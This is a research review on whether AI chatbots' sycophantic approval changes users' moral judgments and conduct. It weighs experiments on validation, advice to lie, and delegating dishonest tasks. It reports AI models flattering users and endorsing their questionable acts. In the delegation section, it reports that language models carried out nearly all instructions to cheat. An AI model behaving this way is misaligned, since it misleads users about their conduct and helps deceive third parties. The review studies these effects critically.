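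Approval of wrongdoing has probably become less common in Anthropic's models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations in which users push back, and found that it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The test was hard because it gave each model the opening of a real conversation in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic. But if some of those conversations came from Opus 4.6, Anthropic had selected them partly because that model did badly on them, so the test may overstate the improvement. Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the drop came from the new training data.

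In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), which describes pre-release tests, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, while discouraging or moralizing replies had become slightly more common. A rate of approval is hard to derive from later cards. For Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator put the model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another AI scored the model's behavior. Anthropic cautions that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios the testers chose.

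OpenAI's evidence on its recent models covers how they handle harmful requests, rather than whether they approve of what users have already done. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled such requests, including requests for help with fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that refuses to help Dana forge a signature might still reassure someone who has already forged one.

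Independent evidence is less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026) compared models by release date and found that every model gave users more supporting than opposing considerations and, on average, agreed with users and flattered them. It found no significant trend since 2024, though the estimated slope was slightly upward. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, since one company's models can improve while the field as a whole does not. But the study wasn't about wrongdoing either, and it came too early to include the models released that autumn.

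The closest thing to a trend in approval of wrongdoing is the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5, in which open approval of harmful acts fell and silence about them grew. Researchers could easily run the same prompts on current models, but they would learn more by also adding disputes in which Reddit users had judged the poster not at fault, writing more prompts about ordinary dishonesty, and scoring praise of the person separately from approval of the act.

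## What does one validating conversation do to a user's judgment and intentions?

People who just talked to an AI that took their side feel more justified in what they did and less inclined to apologize than people whose AI criticized them. It is less clear how much of that gap comes from the approval rather than the criticism, because the main experiments had no neutral baseline. A later study with a neutral baseline found no effect of approval on two related judgments. All these results concern the dispute the user was discussing, so they are evidence about the direct endorsement effect, not spillover.

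Most of the evidence comes from the article in which Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models for sycophancy. They also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States.

### Imagined disputes

In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes and imagined being the person who had posted it. Cheng and colleagues took the disputes from Reddit posts where GPT-4o had cleared the writer but other users had blamed them. In one, a husband tells his family at Christmas, in his brother's home, that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier.

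Participants then read one AI reply. The approving version was GPT-4o's original answer, which assured the husband that he had handled things as cautiously as possible. For the disapproving version, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite that answer using the arguments in the top Reddit comment. The rewrite called his actions poorly thought out and suggested that such insensitivity might be why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family.

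After reading the reply, participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated on a seven-point scale how right their own behavior had been. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so it wouldn't happen again. The average of these three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship.

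People who read the approving reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and were 1.45 points less willing to make repairs. These differences are very large, but the participants had no stake in the dispute and had just read a verdict on it, so some of them may simply have been repeating the AI's conclusion.

The messages are the closest thing in the article to a measure of behavior. In their messages, 75% of people apologized or admitted fault after the AI disapproved of their conduct, and 50% still did after it approved. But Cheng and colleagues had told people to explain why they were "in the right or in the wrong", which invited them to repeat the verdict they had just read. Nobody sent the messages, and Cheng and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

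The experiment also varied the tone of the replies, making some neutral and machine-like and others like those of a close friend. Tone made no detectable difference to either rating. This may be weak evidence that praise for a person's character doesn't matter much, because the friendly approving reply told the husband that his caution showed "a lot of empathy", while the machine-like one did not. However, the friendly disapproving reply was encouraging too, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate praise for the person from approval of the act.

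### A human or an AI label

In the next experiment, 801 people read the same disputes with the machine-like replies. The researchers told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although an AI had written every reply. Approving replies again made people feel more in the right, by about 1.5 points, and less willing to make amends, by about one point.

The label had no significant effect on either rating, and it didn't significantly change the effect of approval. Yet people rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher and trusted its author's morals 1.09 points more when they believed a human, rather than an AI, had written it. Their lower opinion of the AI apparently didn't reduce its influence on them.

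This gives some support for applying research on human advisers to chatbots, at least on how approval affects a person's view of the approved act. It also fits Coffman and Gotthard-Real's finding that advice can excuse a selfish act even when everyone knows the adviser has a reason to flatter. But each combination of label and verdict had only about 200 people. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests the experiment had about an even chance of detecting a half-point difference between the effects of human and AI approval, so the two effects could still differ by a fair amount.

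Approval had larger effects on both ratings among people who considered the adviser more objective. Cheng and colleagues, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), take this as evidence that believing an AI is objective makes its sycophancy more harmful. That may be right, but they didn't assign the belief at random. Someone who finds a reply convincing will probably also call it objective, so being convinced could have led people to see the adviser as objective.

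### Eight turns about a real conflict

The third experiment is the most relevant to someone like Dana, because participants discussed something they had actually done. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and kept those who had been through a conflict very similar to one of four examples, which included going to an ex's art show without telling a partner and leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party. The final 800 participants each described their own conflict to an AI and took eight turns in the conversation.

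The AI was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. Cheng and colleagues told one version to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to regard them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. Both versions had to stay polite and sympathetic, and neither could suggest an action, such as apologizing, unless the user asked about it. This precaution is useful because the disapproving AI could otherwise have told people to apologize, and the study would have measured only whether they agreed.

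Approval still made people feel more in the right, by 1.04 points (an effect size of roughly 0.6), and less willing to make amends, by 0.49 points (roughly 0.26). The drop in willingness was about half as large as in the label experiment and a third as large as in the first experiment, so people seem harder to sway about amends they might really have to make.

The table gives approximate averages for all three experiments, worked out from the published differences and percentages.

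| Experiment | In the right, after disapproval | In the right, after approval | Willing to repair, after disapproval | Willing to repair, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined disputes | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Human or AI label | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Real conflicts | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Even after eight turns of approval, people were on average slightly above the midpoint of the scale in their willingness to make amends, so the approval didn't turn them against apologizing.

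The experiment also can't show whose judgment was better, because the researchers deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts in which reasonable people could side with either party. Calling a user's behavior in such a conflict morally unacceptable goes beyond the facts as much as calling it fine does, and some of the people the AI criticized may have become willing to apologize for something that needed no apology. In the imagined disputes, by contrast, the disapproving AI at least agreed with the Reddit verdict.

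Users didn't seem to notice that the AI had a fixed position. In their written impressions afterwards, 7% of those with the approving AI and 8% of those with the disapproving one described it as objective or unbiased. Stanford (2026) suggests that flattery is hard to spot because the models seldom say outright that the user is right. For example, one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed to come from a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

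### Approval or criticism?

The main weakness of all three experiments is that they compared approval only with disapproval. Suppose that, without talking to an AI, people in the real-conflict experiment would have rated themselves 4.9 for being in the right. Approval would then have raised their rating by 0.3 points and disapproval would have lowered it by 0.7, so disapproval would account for most of the gap. If they would have rated themselves 4.3, approval would account for nearly all of it. The researchers collected the ratings only after the conversation, so the data are consistent with both possibilities.

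The averages in the table don't settle the question. After approval, people felt about equally right in all three experiments, while the ratings after disapproval varied, as one would expect if people start out thinking they are in the right and approval adds little. But willingness to make repairs varied more after approval than after disapproval, which suggests the opposite. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because the experiments used different people and different conflicts.

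Other evidence also suggests that criticism may have caused part of the effect. In the recycling experiment by Longoni and colleagues, criticism had a clearer effect than praise when both were compared with no feedback. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the disapproving AI often brought up why the other person might see things differently, whereas the approving AI did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval narrows users' attention to their own side, but it is just as possible that their attention was already narrow and the disapproving AI widened it.

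Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that a neutral AI is hard to build because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Their experiments establish only that people were less willing to take responsibility after sycophantic replies than after critical ones. Even so, their abstract describes a single interaction as having "reduced" that willingness, and news reports such as The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) repeat the claim.

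That comparison is still useful to a developer deciding whether to train an assistant to object more often. If what Dana did deserved an objection, the harm from a sycophantic reply is the difference between what Dana does after approval and what Dana would have done after a fair objection. But the comparison doesn't establish licensing, because it doesn't show that approval made anyone worse than they were before they opened the chat.

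### A comparison with a neutral AI

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an approving AI with a neutral one. Both used the same version of GPT-4o and the same instructions about tone. The approving AI agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral AI first wrote a reply with no instructions about whose side to take, and a second pass then removed any leftover validation, because the model would otherwise have tended to approve.

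In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the effects of an approving AI and a neutral one after a single conversation about a conflict. People who talked to the approving AI didn't blame the other person more, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The researchers ran this study to explain a different finding and mention it only in a footnote, but it is probably the best available check on the results of Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and Lee also coauthored the newer paper, so the null result doesn't come from a rival team.

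If the study's two groups were about equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, and it would almost certainly have detected one as large as the 0.26 for repair in the real-conflict experiment. But it measured blame and perspective-taking, which are different from feeling in the right or wanting to apologize. Dana could become more convinced that pasting the signature was fine without thinking any worse of the supervisor. So the null result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, though it makes it less likely that approval alone caused the whole difference.

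In other single-conversation experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, users plainly noticed the difference between the approving and neutral AIs. This counts against the possibility that users took the neutral AI as approving too, which would hide a real effect. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation, and those with the approving AI felt that it gave them more validation and recognition (d = 0.73) and more confidence about what to do next (d = 0.39). It did not give them noticeably more information or new perspectives.

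In another experiment, with 592 people, those who had talked to the approving AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26), and expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18). This might be the most worrying effect that still appears in a neutral comparison. If the assistant's approval leaves Dana feeling that the question is settled, Dana is less likely to mention the signature to a colleague who would object. However, the participants only reported feelings and expectations, and nobody checked whether they talked to their friends less.

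The evidence on certainty is less consistent. In a three-week study by the same team, people with an approving AI felt more certain of their views than those with a challenging AI, but not significantly more than those with a neutral one. Without the neutral group, the result would have looked like evidence that approval makes people more certain.

The published criticism of Cheng's article is mainly about a different baseline, the human answers used to judge how sycophantic the models are. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, questions that baseline but accepts that the experiments show a causal effect on users. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that outsiders with no stake in a dispute are a reasonable standard, because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. Resolving this disagreement could change estimates of how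 often assistants approve too readily, but not the effect of approval on the person who receives it.

### Is it the validation or the argument?

An approving reply usually contains both reasons and reassurance, and either could change the user's mind. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tried to separate the two effects. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, there was also a control conversation about dogs and cats. The control makes a better baseline than the challenging chatbot alone, although a chat about pets differs from a neutral discussion of the same political topic.

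Brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. Rathje and colleagues traced this change to the one-sided facts the chatbot presented. Validation mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the finding that a friendly tone did not change how right people felt in the imagined disputes.

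If the same holds for misconduct, "the training took place, so the record is accurate" would do more to convince Dana than warmth would. An assistant could then sound cold and still do harm by listing only the considerations in Dana's favor. But people discussing gun laws or abortion can look for facts on either side, whereas the main facts about Dana's signature came from Dana. Reassurance may matter more in her case because the assistant has little evidence to add.

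People also saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. But in Cheng's real-conflict experiment, people were about equally likely to see the approving and disapproving AIs as objective. Perhaps people expect a chatbot to be biased about politics but not about a quarrel with a sibling.

An assistant that flatters people may not always strengthen their initial leanings. In an experiment whose abstract Human Progress reprints, 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings from economics and other social sciences. The AI's advice favored their initial leanings and used flattering language, yet on average it moved them away from those leanings. One possible reason is that an ordinary assistant, unlike one instructed always to approve, still mentions a few opposing considerations, which may be new to a user who already knows the supporting ones.

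### A change that lasted two weeks

Apart from the three-week study, the experiments described so far measured people right after one conversation, and an effect that fades within an hour could hardly affect what Dana does a week later. The best evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgments for longer comes from a very small study of 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

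When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale. Among the 47 people who returned 14 to 16 days later, it was 6.8. Ratings of the acts people discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ statistically significantly, so it is safer to say that the effect lasted.

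The apparent persuasion could also be a statistical artifact. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate again, even if nothing happens in between, and this would look like persuasion. The neutral scenarios mixed high and low ratings, so the same drift could cancel out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

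Most importantly, the chatbot always argued against the view the participant had just expressed, which is nearly the reverse of sycophancy, and the acts they discussed were committed by strangers. The study suggests that a change in how wrong an act seems can last for two weeks after a conversation, but it didn't test whether approval of the user's own act has such a lasting effect. People who became more lenient about an act also did not significantly lower the punishment they thought it deserved, so a shift in one moral judgment didn't reliably carry over to a closely related one.

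### Where spillover would have to appear

Cheng and colleagues cite Monin and Miller's work on moral credentials and warn that unwarranted affirmation can create an "illusory sense of credentialing independent of merit", but their experiments didn't test that idea. Participants judged the act they had just discussed and said whether they would make amends for it. The AI's endorsement of that act is enough to explain the results, because someone who believes they did nothing wrong has no reason to apologize, whether or not they also feel like a better person.

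One of the three repair questions asked whether people should change something about themselves so that the same thing wouldn't happen again. A person who answers no may be more likely to exclude another relative or keep another secret, but those acts are similar to the original ones. In Dana's case, the equivalent would be pasting another signature, not making a false mileage claim.

The result closest to the licensing theory comes from Rathje and colleagues, who found that agreeing chatbots made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. This could be the first step toward spillover, which is usually explained by a higher moral self-image. But people can think they are more intelligent without thinking they are more moral, and the experiments with children suggest that the two beliefs might even have opposite effects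 on cheating. None of the studies by Rathje, Cheng, Ibrahim or Teng measured misconduct after the conversation, for example by giving participants a chance to take money that wasn't theirs.

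## Do AI advice and delegation change what people actually do?

AI advice and delegation can change what people do. In a large experiment with real money, people lied more after reading an AI's advice to lie. In another, people cheated more when they could delegate the dishonest task to a machine. Neither result shows that an assistant's approval licenses other wrongdoing. The first is evidence of a direct endorsement effect, because the advice concerned the same act that the researchers measured, and the second experiment involved no approval. There seems to be no published experiment that measured cheating or giving after an AI praised its users or approved of what they had done, although a recent one may have been missed.

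### Advice to cheat

The strongest evidence comes from *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the number. One person in ten was paid 50 pence per point reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher group average meant that some people had lied.

Most participants first read a short piece of advice. The researchers had 367 other people write advice encouraging either honesty or dishonesty, then trained GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, to write similar texts. Some participants knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice, while others knew only that either was equally likely. A baseline group read no advice. The table shows the results for the baseline group and for the people who didn't know the source.

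| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 21% |
| Be honest, from an AI | 4.01 | 22% |
| Be honest, from a person | 3.93 | 19% |
| Be dishonest, from an AI | 4.60 | 32% |
| Be dishonest, from a person | 4.59 | 39% |

People with no advice overstated their rolls by about half a point on average. Those an AI advised to lie overstated them by 1.1 points, and the difference between the groups had an effect size of about 0.4. This effect is much larger than the bias-corrected averages for moral licensing overall.

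Knowing that an AI had written the advice to lie made no detectable difference. People who knew reported an average of 4.62, compared with 4.60 for those who didn't. The experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 0.3 points, half the size of the main effect, but it gives no evidence that knowing the advice comes from an AI protects users from its influence.

Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, from either source. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, a review of the field, describes the same pattern, though it probably relies partly on this experiment. One likely reason is that participants already knew they ought to report honestly, so they learned nothing new from the advice, while advice to lie gave those who were tempted an excuse.

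Cheng's experiments lacked a neutral baseline, so the effect of approval can't be separated from the effect of criticism. In the die-roll experiment, nearly all of the gap between the two kinds of advice came from the advice to lie. If the same is true when people discuss their own conflicts, approval accounts for more of the difference in Cheng's results than the missing baseline would lead one to suspect. But the comparison is loose, because a general reminder to be honest is much milder than eight turns of criticism about something a person has actually done.

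The advice also differed from validation in that it urged people to do something profitable they hadn't done yet, whereas Dana's assistant said that a past act was acceptable. Urging probably influences people more than reassurance does. But the participants hadn't asked for advice, and people tend to resist advice they didn't ask for. GPT-J was also far less capable than any current assistant, and its advice was only a paragraph long.

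Another problem is that the researchers gave participants the advice and presented it as help with the decision, so some people may have concluded that the researchers wouldn't mind if they lied. If Dana uses an assistant privately, its advice is no indication of what Dana's employer will tolerate, though advice from an assistant supplied by the employer might be.

To look for the reasons behind the effect, Leib and colleagues also asked participants to rate lying from 0 to 100 after they reported their rolls. Among those who knew the source of the advice, people who had read dishonest advice found lying more justifiable than people who had read honest advice (41 against 28) and thought it more common (76 against 67). Participants mostly held themselves responsible for what they reported. Their average rating was 28, where 50 would mean sharing responsibility equally with the adviser, with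 practically no difference between human and AI advisers.

The effect of AI advice to lie shrank by about a third after accounting for these ratings. People who found lying justifiable or common reported higher numbers, but people who assigned more responsibility to the adviser did not. This suggests that the advice worked by giving people an excuse and making the lie seem normal rather than by spreading responsibility. The evidence is weak, though, because participants gave the ratings after reporting their rolls, and someone who has just lied has a motive to call lying justifiable.

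### Does the advice need a good reason?

An assistant might tell Dana only that the signature was fine, or it might also explain why. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts, not validation, made people's political opinions more extreme, which suggests that the explanation causes most of the harm. But experiments on moral dilemmas suggest that an explanation adds little to the effect of the advice.

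In *Justification optional*, Krügel and colleagues gave 1,269 people advice about a moral dilemma, with or without an ethical argument. People accepted the advice about as readily either way. This was also true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so special trust in chatbots doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that people accept advice because it gives them an easy way out of a dilemma.

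Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, reached a similar conclusion with everyday dilemmas. In one of their three studies, participants talked to a language model that gave good reasons for its recommendation, patently absurd reasons or no reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. In another study, the model's persuasiveness did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy people thought it was.

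The two sets of results may differ because people come to a political discussion with opinions that facts can strengthen, while someone torn over a dilemma may just want an answer. Dana was presumably unsure enough about the signature to ask, so a bare "that was fine" might have been enough. Landes and colleagues found that people balk at absurd reasons, but this would not have protected Dana, because "the training took place" is a sensible reason that leaves a lot out.

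If approval without reasons works as well as approval with reasons, it is also harder to predict which other acts people will use it to excuse, because no stated reason limits it. Whether people extend such approval to other acts is unknown. These experiments measured moral judgments about the dilemma under discussion, so they bear on the direct endorsement effect, but only on the judgment that comes before conduct.

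### Advice that people take home

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem of their own involving health, a career or a relationship, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions from the AI.

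People weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. They reported following even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. An AI grader rated the stakes by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advised actions were.

This makes it plausible that a single conversation could influence Dana a week later, but the figures are weaker evidence of influence than they look. Someone whom GPT-4o advised to see a doctor may have been planning to go anyway. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would need to know how many similar people saw a doctor without it, and a control group that received suggestions about hobbies doesn't provide that number. The answers are also self-reported, and some participants may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

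The study wasn't about wrongdoing either. Luettgau and colleagues had software screen every reply and replace any that looked harmful. They estimate that 0.09% of the replies may have contained harmful advice, and none reached participants. People who readily follow advice to exercise more might hesitate over advice to forge a signature.

In the analysis most relevant to validation, another AI grader scored the conversations for sycophancy. The overall score had no detectable relationship with whether people followed the advice, although the published estimate falls outside its own interval and is presumably a misprint. The researchers later split the score into its parts and found that people were more likely to have followed the advice in conversations where the AI flattered them more.

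The researchers hadn't planned the analysis behind that finding, and they didn't assign flattery at random. A user who is eager to act may write enthusiastic messages that draw compliments, but would have followed the advice without them. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which would be unexpected if advice worked mainly by confirming what they already wanted to do. The study is therefore weak evidence for a direct endorsement effect and no evidence about spillover.

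### Having a machine do it

Some of the largest changes in dishonesty come from experiments in which people gave a task to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls, for one cent per point. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report for them, in one of three ways:

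| Who reported, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on an example the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures for those who did.

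Part of the last drop could come from how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, which is very close to the observed figure. But the choices clearly weren't random. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, its account of the research, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could. That is at least twice the share that random choices would produce.

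Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the machine, without spelling out a lie as they would by writing the rule "if I roll a 2, report a 6." The pattern fits this explanation, but the researchers' questions about participants' moral emotions gave no clear results. The drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules also surprised them, since writing the rules leaves little room for denial.

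These results bear on shifted responsibility but are a poor guide to validation. A machine that carries out a dishonest task resembles the intermediary in Coffman's experiments, not an adviser. Delegation also led to the most cheating when people didn't have to state what they wanted. Users seeking validation have to describe the act before an assistant can approve of it, as Dana did with the pasted signature, so their conversations mostly lack the deniability that made cheating easy in these experiments.

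If Dana asked an assistant to fill out the mileage claim and "make sure I'm not out of pocket", and it added sixty miles without comment, it would be doing the dishonest work and might also seem to approve of it. Köbis and colleagues found that language models often go along with such requests. In a later die-roll study, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out about 98% of instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human assistants refused more often, even though they would have earned a bonus for obeying. In a similar experiment on reporting income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the time.

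The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The experiments also can't show whether a machine's compliance encourages people to cheat, because participants wrote their instructions before they knew what the machine would do. When people could write in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions were requests to cheat, and in the die-roll task people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people.

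Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behavior with delegation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But it also cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with another person.

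Cohn's participants cheated three times as much in front of a machine as in front of a person, which suggests they didn't feel very observed by the machine. If licensing depends on an audience, the effect found with human observers is therefore less likely to carry over to a conversation with an AI. However, Cohn's participants received no praise, and a talkative assistant may feel more like a person than their machine did.

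### Do other people accept the excuse?

If Dana's employer discovers a second pasted signature, Dana might answer that an AI said it was fine. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested how well such an excuse works. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 points and giving 40 to an environmental charity. Some read advice from a person or GPT-4 before choosing.

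Another 633 people then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent deducted three points from the person they were judging.

People who kept everything without any advice received an average of 5.4 points of punishment. This fell to 4.3 after advice to be selfish and rose to 6.1 after advice to be generous. It made no difference whether the selfish advice came from an AI (4.33) or a person (4.35). Either way, it reduced the punishment by only about a fifth, which saved the selfish person roughly 3 points out of 100.

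The judges also placed much more blame on the person who had acted than on the adviser. They held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one, but this had no visible effect on how much they punished. The higher punishment after generous advice suggests that consulting an assistant can backfire. If the assistant had told Dana not to paste signatures and Dana had done it anyway, the employer might well be harsher than if Dana had never asked.

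The experiment may overstate how much advice matters to a real employer. Each participant judged ten cases and answered questions about the advice before every decision, which must have drawn attention to it. They also never saw the advice, so they couldn't dismiss it as foolish. Leib and colleagues mention an attorney whose filings contained false information after he relied on AI tools. A judge still recommended a fine of $15,000.

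This result concerns whether other people think responsibility has shifted, and it fits what Coffman and Gotthard-Real found with human advisers. It doesn't show that people behave worse because they expect to have an excuse. The researchers collected the 60 original choices only to give the judges real behavior to punish.

### Giving, and the missing test of spillover

*How Human–Chatbot Interaction Impairs Charitable Giving*, by Zhou, Fei and colleagues (2022), has the title that comes closest to a spillover claim. In an analysis of existing data and two experiments with imagined scenarios, people donated less after interacting with a chatbot than after interacting with a person. The researchers attribute this to a colder style of moral reasoning, in which people weigh consequences more and duties less.

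But the study compared a chatbot with a human, not an approving chatbot with a neutral one. People may give more when dealing with another person, without the chatbot making them any less generous. The reduction in giving was smaller when the chatbot communicated more sociably. That gives no support to the idea that a warm chatbot makes people less generous, but it isn't evidence for or against licensing, because sociability isn't praise. The study didn't test licensing, since nobody approved of the participants or their past actions, and it doesn't bear on the direct endorsement effect or shifted responsibility either.

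Researchers at the University of Bern are running a trial, *Donations in the digital age* (2025), which they expect to finish in February 2027. It should provide more evidence on how interacting with machines affects donations, but it concerns fundraising and does not appear to involve praise.

Recent work on AI advice has mostly measured outcomes other than spillover into unrelated behavior. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalized language models, summarizes research on how sycophantic advice affects people's feelings about their relationships, how often people say they follow advice, and how readily they accept moral advice. All of these outcomes concern the subject of the conversation. To test spillover, researchers would have to let an AI approve of one thing and then measure dishonesty or generosity in something unrelated. None of the experiments described here did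 this.

The die-roll results give a rough idea of how hard a spillover effect would be to find. Advice to lie about a roll changed what people reported about that same roll, minutes later, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Approval of a pasted signature should affect a mileage claim a week later much less. Leib and colleagues had about 200 people in each group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. An experiment of that size would probably miss a spillover effect.

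## Which effects would carry over to repeated affirmation from a chatbot?

The effects most likely to persist with repeated approval are those tied to the specific acts an assistant approves of. Repeated approval could give users an excuse for each of those acts and gradually loosen their standards for similar ones. It is less likely to keep raising their moral self-image, and so less likely to make them behave worse in general. No published study seems to have examined misconduct after weeks of approval from a chatbot, so these judgments rest on evidence of how repeated conversations affect users' feelings, opinions and preferences.

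### Twelve conversations in three weeks

The best evidence on repetition is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The researchers based the topics on actions that might be unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that agreeing with the user could do some harm.

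By the end, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral AI (d = 0.19). The sycophantic AI's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 vs. 5.70, d = 0.20) and reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice.

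The sycophantic AI's approval had no detectable effect on how people saw themselves. Their intellectual humility was practically the same as with the neutral AI (d = 0.01), and they didn't rate themselves reliably higher against the average person (d = 0.06). The published p-value implies that the true effect on this comparison is probably between −0.05 and 0.17, so a large rise is unlikely. There was weak evidence that people rated themselves more favorably against specific people in their lives (d = 0.11, p = 0.08). However, the self-rating questions covered more than morality, and someone could come to feel more honest without feeling better than average overall.

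Ibrahim and colleagues also asked what actions people had taken on the AI's advice, but the main text of their article reports no results for that question or for cheating, lying or giving. The trial therefore shows how three weeks of approval affected some of the steps that might lead to misconduct, but not whether any misconduct followed.

The trial may also understate the effect on the heaviest users. The researchers decided who received approval, whereas in everyday use people can look for it. In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who keep returning to an assistant for reassurance may have far more than the trial's 12 conversations, and may also be more easily influenced by the reassurance. There is little support so far for their being more easily influenced, though,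 since the team found no sign that agreeable or trusting people were more affected.

### Does praise lose its force?

Praise seems to do little for people's self-esteem when they expect it. Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017), in *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, told 40 people that strangers had read their online profiles and said whether they liked them. The supposed strangers belonged to four groups, which approved of the participant 85%, 70%, 30% or 15% of the time. Participants knew which groups approved more often, and after every few ratings they reported how good they felt about themselves. Approval raised their self-esteem most when it came from the group that gave it least often.

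The researchers explained this with a model in which self-esteem depends on surprise, meaning the approval a person receives minus the approval they expected:

self-esteem = baseline + w × (latest surprise + γ × the one before + γ² × the one before that + …)

Here w is how strongly a person reacts to surprises, and γ is the share of a surprise's influence that remains after the next rating. The average γ was about 0.65, so about 12% of the influence remains after five more ratings.

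Suppose approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, and Dana's assistant approves 19 times out of 20. Once Dana has learned to expect this, each approval exceeds her expectation by only 0.05. Approval from a friend who approves half the time exceeds her expectation by 0.5, ten times as much. One objection from the assistant falls 0.95 below her expectation, enough to cancel 19 approvals. These differences average zero, so steady praise leaves Dana's self-esteem at its baseline.

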